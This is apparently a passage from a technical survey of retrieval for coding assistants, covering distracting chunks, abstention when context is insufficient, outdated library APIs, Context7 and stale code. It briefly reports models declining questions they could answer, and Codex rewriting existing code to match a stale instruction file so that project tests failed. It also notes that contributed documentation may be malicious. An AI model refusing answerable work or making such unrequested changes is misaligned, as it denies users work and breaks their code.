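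They applied this to a 3-billion-parameter model completing function calls in RepoEval, with ten retrieved chunks per task. Only 15% of the chunks helped and 5.6% did harm, but the harmful ones were spread over almost 20% of the tasks. The model got 39.1% of the completions exactly right with no chunks and 47.3% with all ten. Removing the harmful chunks raised the score with retrieval to 50.0%, while removing the neutral ones changed almost nothing.

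A real assistant doesn't know the right completion, so it can't compute these scores. Li and colleagues trained models on 400,000 labelled chunks to predict the label and keep only the chunks predicted to be helpful, which cut the retrieved text by about 80%. On tasks with at least one harmful chunk, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 11.0% of function calls correctly with no retrieval, 10.6% with all ten chunks and 22.8% with the filter.

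Some of that improvement may come from the extra training, which also taught the model to complete code. Li and colleagues tested filtering more fairly by using the 3-billion-parameter filter to choose chunks for other models. When models could see the code on both sides of the gap, GPT-3.5-turbo improved from 34.2% to 36.3% and a Qwen coding model from 41.8% to 46.0%. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the test, improved only from 54.9% to 55.0%. Strong models probably ignore most bad chunks without help, in which case filtering mainly helps by shortening the prompt.

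Judging each chunk separately can miss useful combinations. For example, one chunk might define a function and another show how to call it, and neither may help much alone. *RepoShapley* (2026) trains a filter on labels that take such combinations into account. It found that the filter of Li and colleagues tends to keep very few chunks when each one has only a weak effect. However, keeping only the chunks that either filter had rejected made the completions much worse, which suggests that both filters mostly discard the right chunks.

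An assistant can also skip the search when it doesn't need one. *Repoformer* (2024) found that searching is usually unnecessary and trains a model to decide whether it needs code from other files. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this approach used about 30% less retrieved text than searching every time. It was also usually slightly more accurate when the model could see the code on both sides of the gap it was filling. When the model saw only the code before the gap, it sometimes did worse, perhaps because it is harder to tell what other code is needed without seeing what comes next.

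### Distracting passages

A passage can mislead a model even when the right passage is beside it. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway. They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2.

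They then put each kind of distractor next to a passage with the right answer, using questions people had typed into Google. The seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered 79 to 84% of the questions correctly when they had only the right passage. A weak distractor lowered their accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, and a hard one lowered it by 6 to 12. The 70-billion-parameter model had the smallest loss.

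For example, one question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor, which Amiraz and colleagues had another model write, described it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still gave that film as its answer.

Irrelevant passages near the top of a search ranking distract models more than lower-ranked ones. This makes sense, because a passage that resembles an answer enough to rank high is likely to mislead the model for the same reason. In code search, the nearly correct functions that Kapoor and Khan planted in their collection are a good example of passages that should rank high and mislead a model.

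Training on hard distractors helps small models. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about 7 points on three sets of questions it hadn't trained on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training on hard distractors was at most 2.6 points better than training on ordinary search results, and on one set it was slightly worse.

### Longer contexts

Distraction and length are easy to confuse, because adding search results to a prompt usually adds both. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated them with 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. Each question came with the right document alone, with other documents on the same topic, or with random documents of about the same length. Four extra documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt, from a median of 116,000 characters to between 360,000 and 385,000. These are the shares of correct answers:

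| Model | Right document only | With four random documents | With four documents on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Extra length lowered each model's score by one to four points. Documents on the same topic lowered GPT-5-mini's score by another four points and Grok 4.3's by another two or three, but didn't lower Gemini 3.5 Flash's any further. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, and two points is about five questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even with only the right document in the prompt, all three models got about a quarter of the questions wrong, a far larger loss than the extra documents caused.

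Luo and colleagues kept the right document in the same position whenever they compared models, because earlier experiments had found that models use text at the start or end of a long prompt better than text in the middle. Developers therefore have a reason to put the best matches at the start or end. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant text that lowers accuracy, and proposed splitting the retrieved text into parts.

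In CodeRAG-Bench, most models wrote the best code with five documents in the prompt and did worse with ten. Those models had short context limits, so the best number for a current model is probably higher.

### When the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer

When the context doesn't contain the answer, a model can say so, answer from memory or make something up. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, examines which of these models do. It defines a context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the study's researchers, illustrates this with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error means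 is on the right subject but insufficient. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, after checking that it agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On one standard set of questions, more than half of the contexts were insufficient. The models did much better with sufficient contexts, but even then they usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

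Models declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Much of this is what a developer would want, since the documents answer some of the questions. Worryingly, though, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a small Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of the questions when it had no context and to 66.1% when it had insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may be harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

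Declining whenever the context is insufficient would be too cautious, because the larger models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, and in other cases the model filled a gap in the documents from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to decline. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% over using confidence alone, except for one combination of model and question set, where it made no difference.

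*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer models on a harder case, in which the answer is missing from both the documents and the model's memory. The documents were the wiki for the game Minecraft as of March 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions were about things added later. One asked how many points of protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 correctly replied that the text didn't contain the answer, while Qwen3 wrote that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and therefore gave 0 points.

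Thakur and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it states that the model lacks the information. Models gave such replies to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without documents and 56.4% after one search. Many of the other replies without documents were denials like Qwen3's or invented answers, which may be why this result seems to contradict the Google study. The retrieved pages probably helped by showing what the wiki does cover.

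Results got worse when models could ask for up to two further searches. They admitted that the answer was missing in only 46.4% of cases, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about the Magma Cube and answered from that. Further searches could add little because the first had already found the right chunk for 91% of the answerable questions. Google's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching until the context is sufficient. This approach suits questions whose answer is spread over several documents, but it needs a way to stop when the answer isn't there.

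Newer and larger models were not reliably better at admitting gaps in their knowledge. Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might contain newer items. Adding this to the prompt would be easy and might have prevented some denials.

Training a model to decline can also make it decline questions it could answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way acknowledged missing information in 89.3% of cases, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction between documents but declined about a quarter of the questions that had enough information. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that adding five search results before every question made three models do worse than they did with no documents. Two were Qwen models that declined when they found no answer in the results, though they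 could sometimes have answered from memory.

### What citations can and cannot guarantee

Citations let a reader check an answer, as when the web shop's assistant pointed to lines 41 to 45 of a file. A program can easily confirm that the file exists and contains the quoted lines, but those lines may still not support the answer.

Joren and colleagues distinguish between a context that allows some answer and one that supports the particular answer a model gave. In one of their examples, the text states that Ali lives in Paris, and the question asks for the country. An answer of "France" could cite that sentence accurately, but Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Qwen3 could have cited the real wiki page on horse armor for its claim that copper armor doesn't exist. The page doesn't mention copper, but it is old, and copper armor could have been added since. Claims that something is missing are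 especially hard to cite because usually no passage states them.

A language model can check each claim against its cited passage, as in the optional second pass that Horváth and Pietriková built but didn't test. Such a check would have missed the errors of the delegating agents in the SWE-QA comparison, which often described the wrong piece of code accurately. It would also miss a false statement in the source. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. Instructing the models to decline when the evidence was bad didn't prevent wrong answers. A citation to an altered passage would pass the check because the passage fully supports the wrong answer.

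### Reranking and running the code

Reranking should reduce the number of bad passages in the prompt, but its measured effects are mixed. In CodeRAG-Bench, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score on project code from 48.0% to 49.6% but lowered its score on short exercises from 73.8% to 64.0%. The reranker was a small general-purpose model, and one trained on code might have done better. But Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages left after reranking are more distracting than those from the first search. In *DeclineCraft*, adding reranking and query rewriting together made all 12 models tested less likely to admit that information was missing. Reranking is therefore most useful when the collection usually contains the answer.

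Running a program immediately exposes an invented method such as filesystem.isfile, without relying on anyone's judgement of the text. Hydra reduced errors caused by names that don't exist or calls with the wrong arguments. Failed tests then made up a larger share of the errors, since more programs ran far enough to reach the tests.

The results of Le-Anh and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much running the tests helps. They let each model make five attempts and counted how often at least one passed, which an assistant could match by testing all five and keeping one that passes. With Hydra's context, making five attempts instead of one raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on RepoExec from 43.6% to 46.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 23.3% to 34.4%. Without any code from the project, GPT-4.1 mini reached only 25.6% in five attempts. Retrying therefore did not make up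 for the missing code, at least when the model never saw the error messages. A coding agent does see them, and can search the project after calling a method that doesn't exist.

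## Changed library APIs: when the right documentation is retrieved and the code is still wrong

Running the code also exposes calls to functions that a library no longer has. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and parameters that it offers to other code. Maintainers rename, move, change and eventually remove parts of it. A language model trained on the old version sometimes writes the old call even when its context describes the change.

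### One removed function

A histogram function sorts numbers into equal ranges and counts how many fall into each. The Python library NumPy has one, and for years SciPy, a library built on NumPy, offered the same function under its own name. Either of these lines would work:

```
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)
```

Both lines gave the counts 1, 2 and 1. SciPy's maintainers then removed their copy, so the first line now stops the program with an error. Changing one word fixes it, but a model trained before the removal learned from working programs that used both lines, with nothing to show that the first would later fail.

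Training a model after the removal doesn't fully solve this, because the old programs are still on GitHub. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) argues that models write outdated calls partly because old repositories are full of them, whatever the training cutoff. It proposes further training that makes a model unlearn the old call and prefer the replacement in the same surrounding code. Most developers can't retrain the model they use, so they have to describe the change in its prompt.

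Old calls also tend to fail some time after they are deprecated. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, tracked 830 deprecated functions, classes and methods, which maintainers had told users to replace with something else, and ran each old call against successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still worked after the announcement, but by August 2025 at least two thirds of all the calls had stopped working. An assistant's outdated code can therefore pass every test today and break when someone upgrades the library a year later.

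### Giving the model the documentation

In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested whether models follow documentation that contradicts or goes beyond their training data. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' training data ended. The maintainers replaced a deprecated function with another in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, often by changing a single parameter, and added a new function in 97.

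For each change, the model had to write a short program that used the updated function correctly. The prompt included the right text without a search step, so a poor search can't explain any of the failures. One version of the prompt had only a description of the change, such as that SciPy has removed scipy.histogram and programmers should use numpy.histogram directly. Another version added the function's full documentation, with its parameters and usage notes.

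Ashik and colleagues scored the programs in two steps. GPT-5 mini first judged whether each program contained an attempt, even a wrong one, to use the updated function. It agreed with human judges on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. The adoption rate is the share of programs that contained an attempt. Ashik and colleagues then tried to run those programs with the exact library version that introduced the change. The executable rate is the share of them that ran.

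The first step is necessary because a program can run without error while ignoring the documentation, for example by using an older function when the task is to use a new one. The executable rate alone makes the models look better than they are because it leaves out the programs that failed the first step. The last column below instead divides the number of programs that passed both steps by all 2,970 attempts.

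| What the prompt contained | Adopted the change | Ran, of those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

(The first two columns give each kind of change equal weight and the last gives each program equal weight, so the last is not exactly the product of the other two.)

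The self-check prompt told the model to reason about the change before writing the program, then confirm that the program didn't contain the old function, included every required parameter and had no invented arguments. If a check failed, the model had to rewrite the program. Together, these instructions raised the executable rate by 7.5 points, which Ashik and colleagues report as a relative gain of 11%. Most of the gain came from the check rather than the reasoning.

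The kind of change mattered as well. These are the executable rates averaged over the 11 models:

| Change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function replaced | 45.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Existing function modified | 44.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| New function added | 37.5% | 63.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing a function was the easiest, probably because many of the replacements, like numpy.histogram, had existed for years and the models could already use them. Modified functions were the hardest. Their names stay the same, so the call looks familiar, and the model has to account for a change in one parameter. Documentation even seemed to hurt two models on modified functions. With it, CodeLlama-13B's executable rate fell from 41.9% to 14.3%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 77.7% to 70.2%. Ashik and colleagues don't explain either drop.

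A program that ran may still be wrong, because the test only required it to finish without an error.

### How much of the failure is memory

Ashik and colleagues call the problem a context-memory conflict, in which the prompt says one thing and the model's training another. One of their examples concerns numpy.unique_values, which NumPy 2.0.0 introduced in June 2024. It returns the distinct values in an array. An older function, numpy.unique, does much the same. GPT-4o mini had the new function's documentation in its prompt, along with the instructions to reason and check its work. It wrote this:

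```
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The new function's name became the name of a variable, and the call went to the old function.

Models easily make this mistake because the two names start the same way. After writing np.unique, the model has to continue with either an opening bracket or "_values". In its training data, an opening bracket almost always came next. The continuation "_values" appears only in the prompt, and the few mentions there have to outweigh thousands of programs.

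This kind of conflict accounts for fewer of the failures than the study's framing suggests, though. With the most helpful prompt, 976 programs still failed, and GPT-5 mini sorted them by cause. In 195 of them, the model hadn't adopted the change. It ignored the new specification in 42.1% of these, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. The last two groups, in which the old call appeared, total about 56 programs, or 6% of all failures.

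The other 781 programs used the right function but didn't run. In 26.6% of these, the parameters were wrong. In 16%, the model assumed behaviour that the function doesn't have, such as returning a different type of result. Another 9.5% misused the function in other ways. The remaining 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes. The model may have remembered some of the wrong parameters rather than made them up, but the categories don't distinguish between the two.

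These models could be expected to make many ordinary mistakes. Ten of the 11 were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, built on training data from 2023 or earlier, and the eleventh was GPT-4o mini. A strong model of late 2026 would rarely make a syntax error in a short program, so the 66.4% is a poor estimate of how often a current assistant fails when it has the right documentation.

### Version-specific tests of stronger models

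*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on 328 Python tasks, each for a specified library version. One task is to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library, with the smoothing set to 1.5. GPT-4o mini set the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen the right one in training. Picking it out from the other versions is a different skill from following documentation for something new. Without documentation, the best models solved 48 to 51% of the tasks.

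Misra and colleagues then added a search over 536 pages of documentation, which gave the model the three best matches. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score, at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so it caused some of the remaining failures. Misra and colleagues didn't test the models with all the relevant pages, which would have shown how many.

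Error messages helped more than documentation did. Without documentation, GPT-4.1 reached 63.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 44.2% to 70.4% when they could see the error from a test and try again. These tests may have been unusually informative, since the one for the seaborn task included the replacement parameters. Access to the internet and a terminal made less difference. Claude Code had both and scored 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model scored without tools.

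Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, provide newer evidence. They compared what models know about stable functions, which stayed the same across about ten versions of PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy, with what they know about evolving ones, which the maintainers added, removed or modified. The models answered from memory, choosing the right function and recalling its parameters. These are average scores out of 100:

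| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 80.2 | 68.9 |

All these models have far more built-in knowledge than the ones Ashik and colleagues tested, but their scores still drop six to eleven points when a function has changed. The gap was widest for the newest library versions. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but their scores fell just as quickly from one version to the next. The main test didn't let the models reason before answering. When Cipollone and colleagues repeated part of it with three models that could, the scores rose but the gap remained.

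Cipollone and colleagues removed library calls from real project code and asked models to fill them in. Describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but also giving the library's version number brought no further gain. The models changed some answers in response to the number, but they didn't know enough about each version to change them correctly. When asked for a function's complete list of parameters, they typically gave parameters from another version 6 to 14% of the time.

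Cipollone and colleagues treat the gain from the description as evidence that documentation helps, but the gain may mostly show that the surrounding code didn't make clear which function the programmer wanted. The description never contradicted what GPT-5.5 had learned in training, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model would follow documentation that did.

A coding agent could avoid these errors by looking up each function, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. A model that confidently remembers an old function won't notice a gap, and tests won't reveal the problem if the old call still runs.

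In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lists the libraries a task needs, always searches the web for their official documentation, and then writes the program. It checks the program's imports (the lines that load parts of a library) against the documentation and sends any errors back for correction. They tested it on 300 tasks that use fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications.

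With GPT-5, the share of programs that compiled rose only from 81% to 85%, and the number of library errors fell from 168 to 104. Eighteen of the 64 errors it avoided were harmless unused imports. Imports from the wrong place in a library, the error that a reorganized library causes most directly, fell only from 35 to 31. The weaker DeepSeek-V3 improved from 71% to 83%. Documentation was the most useful part of the system: DeepSeek-V3 made 114 library errors with the full system, 177 without the documentation, and 196 with no system at all. A program that compiles may still be wrong, since compiling doesn't run its logic.

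Majdoub and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, to write a program that uses the LangChain framework to answer questions about a PDF. Three of the program's imports used outdated locations. The model chose the right components and used each for its intended purpose, but LangChain's developers had moved them.

### Context7

Developers can add a documentation lookup to their own coding assistants. Context7, a widely used service made by Upstash, does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models tools. It works in two steps.

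The assistant first looks up the library in Context7's catalogue by sending its name and the user's question to a tool called resolve-library-id, which returns matching entries. According to Glama's *Resolve Context7 Library ID*, a directory page for the tool, the choice among them depends on how similar the names are, how relevant the library's description is, and the entry's reputation and coverage. The web framework Next.js, for example, has the ID /vercel/next.js, and an ID can also end in a version number.

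The assistant then sends the ID and a question to a second tool, query-docs, which returns passages of documentation. According to Josh and Akar's *Context7 Without Context Bloat*, a semantic search on the server finds candidate passages in a vector database, and a reranker keeps the ones that answer the question. Before Upstash added the reranker, assistants often called the service several times before finding something useful. In Upstash's own tests, the change cut the documentation in the context from about 9,700 tokens per question to 3,300.

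The developer can choose a version by naming it in the prompt. The Context7 README includes the example "How do I set up Next.js 14 middleware? use context7", and the service then matches the version. Neither tool takes the project's list of installed libraries as an input, so the service receives the project's version only if the developer or the assistant includes it in the request.

The language model, not the developer, writes the query. This protects the developer's privacy, but if the model has no information about an API change, its query may be about the old function.

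The documentation can also be out of date. When someone requests a library, Context7 checks the age of its copy and starts a background refresh if the copy is older than a limit based on the library's popularity, according to Context7's *Keeping Libraries Fresh*. The request that triggers the refresh probably still gets the old copy. Private libraries need a manual refresh. The quality of the text also varies. The service at first used only the documentation files in each project's repository, and Upstash's *How Context7 Researches Its Own Weak Spots* (2026) acknowledges that some projects have poor ones. Because the collection is open to contributions, some of the text may be false or malicious, and Context7 doesn't guarantee that its entries are accurate or secure.

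### Two tests of Context7

Upstash's *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without Context7 on 50 programming questions. The model had no internet access in either case. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers with the current documentation and ran the code, and a person reviewed its verdicts.

Without Context7, all 50 answers departed from the current documentation, and 13 had code that didn't run. With it, 8 departed from the documentation and 1 had code that didn't run. The number of outdated patterns fell from 72 to 8. In one of the eight, the model acknowledged that Context7 had returned the correct current documentation but still used the old pattern. So the behaviour that Ashik and colleagues found in small models also occurs in a strong one, though apparently less often.

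Upstash acknowledges that all 50 unaided answers were guaranteed to fail, because it chose questions about libraries that had changed since the model's training. The test also graded answers against the kind of text that only the model using Context7 had received. It shows that Context7 can deliver the right text and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually uses it, but not how often developers' everyday questions need the service or whether it is better than letting the assistant search the web.

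Chen (2025), in *We Tested Context7 With ZK Documentation*, got the opposite result with the same model. ZK is a Java framework for building web applications. Claude Code wrote ten questions about it and an answer key based on the official documentation, and later graded the answers against that key. The answers scored 73.8% from memory and 59% with Context7. With Context7, eight of the ten answers were worse and two were the same. The largest drop, from 65% to 20%, was on a question about how ZK defends against a type of web attack.

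Chen suggests that Context7 is better at quick syntax lookups than at questions about concepts and architecture. Ten questions and one run are too few to support this, and an AI system wrote the answer key and marked the answers. The claim is still plausible, because a search that returns only a few passages misses much of an explanation spread over a long guide, and earlier sections showed models doing worse with insufficient context than with none.

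The two tests don't really contradict each other. One used questions about changes the model couldn't have known, where any correct documentation helps. The other used mostly questions about long-standing features that the model already knew fairly well, where a few partial passages could only distract it. Neither test provides much evidence about other libraries, other models or questions that fall between these two kinds.

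### Documentation newer than the library

All these experiments either treat the newest API as the right one or give the model the version it needs. The newest documentation is often wrong for a real project, because the project uses an older version of the library. Teams commonly pin their libraries, fixing the exact version in a file so that an upgrade can't break anything unexpectedly.

If a project pins NumPy to 1.26, for example, numpy.unique_values doesn't exist, but an assistant that has read the current documentation might call it and crash the program. GPT-4o mini's answer, np.unique(array), would be correct for this project, even though Ashik and colleagues rightly counted it as a failure for NumPy 2.0.0.

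Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list their libraries and found that many pinned versions were well behind the latest release. Many projects used versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy that were several years old. An assistant that always retrieves the latest documentation would mislead some developers on these projects, most often where a library changes quickly.

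A model that chooses the library version itself can also pick the wrong version for correct code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined programs that a model had written along with a list of library versions that wouldn't install. The experiment left each program unchanged and tried neighbouring releases of the library. Once a release installed, the code mostly matched its API, so the fault lay in the version number.

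The simplest precaution is to get the library's version from the project and retrieve the documentation for that version. Naming the version without supplying its documentation isn't enough, since the models in LibEvoBench gained nothing from it. If the documentation service doesn't have the right version, a coding agent working on the developer's machine can usually read the library's source code instead, because most Python libraries install it there. The agent can use grep to find a function's definition and check its parameters. The installed code always matches the version in use, while an online copy may not.

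A deprecated call that still works won't fail a test run in the project's own environment, but the library may print a warning. A developer can set Python to treat such warnings as errors during testing, so the old call fails while someone is still working on the code.

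## Old repository code: an experiment on stale retrieval

Library maintainers usually announce changes to public functions, but a developer working inside a project may add a parameter to a helper function and mention it only in a commit message. A language model has probably never seen the helper in training, so it depends on whatever copy the search returns. If the index is stale, the search returns an old copy, and nothing in the code shows its age.

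In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how models use outdated code. They gave two models the same short programming tasks repeatedly and changed only the version of a helper function in the prompt.

### One function in two versions

Weng and colleagues searched the recent history of five popular Python projects (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich) for commits that changed a function's parameters. They found 31 candidates and kept 17. In 13 of these, the old and new versions differ by one argument, and in the other four by two or three. The old version always comes from the commit just before the change.

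One sample comes from Click, a library for building command-line programs. The helper, `_nullpager`, prints plain text as a last resort when Click can't show it through a pager, a program that displays long text one screen at a time. Without type annotations and function bodies, the sample looks like this (the comments are not in the prompt):

```
def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):     # the model completes this

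def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...    # old version
def _nullpager(stream, color): ...               # current version
```

The task in the prompt is to complete `invoke_target` by calling the helper in the retrieved code. Given the old version, both models called `_nullpager` with three arguments. That call would crash in the current project because the function accepts only two.

The prompt names the helper only in the retrieved code and doesn't indicate which version is current. The snippet labels in the first run gave hints, so Weng and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with neutral labels. In both runs, the models made 28 outdated calls from old code in 34 attempts.

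Each task ran under five conditions: the current version only, the old version only, no retrieved code, both versions with the current one first, and both with the old one first. A program then compared each answer with two patterns, one for a call that fits the current parameters and one for a call that fits the old ones.

### What the models wrote

The table shows how many of the 17 answers contained each kind of call. The rest matched neither pattern.

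| Code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, outdated call | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, current call | gpt-4.1-mini, outdated call | gpt-4.1-mini, current call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Old version | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Qwen got a perfect score with current code partly because Weng and colleagues had dropped two samples that it failed in that condition. With the two restored, Qwen still made the outdated call in 15 of 19 samples when it was given old code.

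With both versions in the prompt, Qwen made four outdated calls and gpt-4.1-mini made five, whichever version came first. Only two of Qwen's four samples were the same in both orders, so order may matter for some tasks, but the set is too small to show it.

Of the 28 outdated calls made from old code, 22 left out an argument that the current function has and five passed one that it no longer takes. In the remaining case, Qwen rewrote the old helper and called its own copy. The two models mostly failed on the same samples, with 12 in common.

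### Wrong in a particular direction

Models given old code wrote about as few correct calls as models given no code, but they made different mistakes. Without retrieved code, they wrote calls that matched neither the old nor the current version of the project, while with old code, most of their answers were exactly right for the outdated version. Models given current code never wrote an outdated call, so the models were following whichever version was retrieved.

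An outdated function call is harder to notice than a mistake caused by missing information. A coding agent that has no information about a helper may look for it, and a reviewer may spot an invented function name. An outdated call has a real name and plausible arguments, so a reviewer who remembers the function from last month could approve it.

The prompts make the contrast sharper than it would be in practice. Without retrieved code, the model usually didn't know the helper's name, so it was unlikely to write an outdated call to it. The one task that both models solved without retrieved code uses `Session.get`, a well-known function in Requests that they probably remembered. With only the old version, the model had instructions to use the helper shown and almost no reason to doubt it. A careful programmer would have written the same call, and a stronger model would probably not do much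 better, because it would also lack information about the current version.

The conditions with both versions test judgement more, and their low error rate is surprising because the prompt doesn't reveal which version is newer. The wrapper function may have helped. In the Click sample, `invoke_target` has a `generator` parameter that only the old helper accepts, and Qwen made the outdated call in both orders. Most of the changes added an argument. If the wrappers in those samples list the new argument, only the current helper accepts it, which would point the model to the right version. Weng and colleagues attribute the low error rate to the presence of current code and don't test whether the wrappers contributed.

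### Limits of the experiment

Seventeen samples are enough to show that the effect exists, but not to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for the rate of outdated calls is 66% to 97% for Qwen and 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. Every sample involves a parameter change in a mature Python library. Results may differ for functions that were moved, were renamed, or changed behaviour while keeping the same parameters.

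Weng and colleagues also didn't run any of the code. Their patterns can miss a correct call in an unusual form, which they suspect happened with one HTTPX sample. The patterns would also count a call as outdated if it left out a new argument that has a default value, even though the call still works.

The researchers chose the snippets themselves instead of using a search, so the model always received the right function, in its old version, its current version, or both. They describe the old-code condition as an upper bound and don't estimate how often a real index would produce it. Cursor's index synchronized about every five minutes, so it would normally have held the old version only briefly. The risk is larger with sources that nobody refreshes, such as a snapshot of another team's repository.

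### Larger and newer tests

*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) reports a larger test. Yadav, who develops MemStrata, a memory product for coding assistants, had a language model read 707 bug fixes from SWE-bench and kept 130 that changed a single value, such as a function's name. For each fix, the search collection held the old and new values in two otherwise identical sentences. When the answering model had to commit to an answer, it gave the old value 36% of the time. Adding a reranker did not lower the rate (38%), because a reranker also cannot tell which sentence is newer. MemStrata, which retires the old value when a new one arrives, reduced the rate to about zero.

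The comparison favours MemStrata, because Yadav kept only changes that MemStrata's own software could parse. Some scenarios may also not be real. One published example is a change of FastAPI version in a requirements file, which is odd for a benchmark of fixes to libraries such as Django and SymPy. But the plain search fairly represents an index that holds old and new versions without dates, and a model that guesses between them will often be wrong.

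Current models also make mistakes with old text. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), agents answered 40 factual questions by searching and reading files. Some files contained a planted error, which a program corrected as soon as an agent had read it, leaving the error only in the agent's context. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files were correct from the start. The agents could have reopened the files at any time, but nothing prompted them to. The failure rate in ordinary programming is probably much lower, because these questions were about general facts and the files changed at the worst possible moment.

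Agents recover more easily when the old information fails as soon as they use it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied files such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of every session. The file for pyflow, a Python analysis framework, gave a test command for a folder that the maintainers had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, but they fixed the bug in 79, the same number as with a corrected file. Sonnet 5.5 made about two extra tool calls per run because of the old line. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would have the same problem.

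Outdated coding conventions are more harmful because nothing crashes. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code used another, such as print statements versus a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

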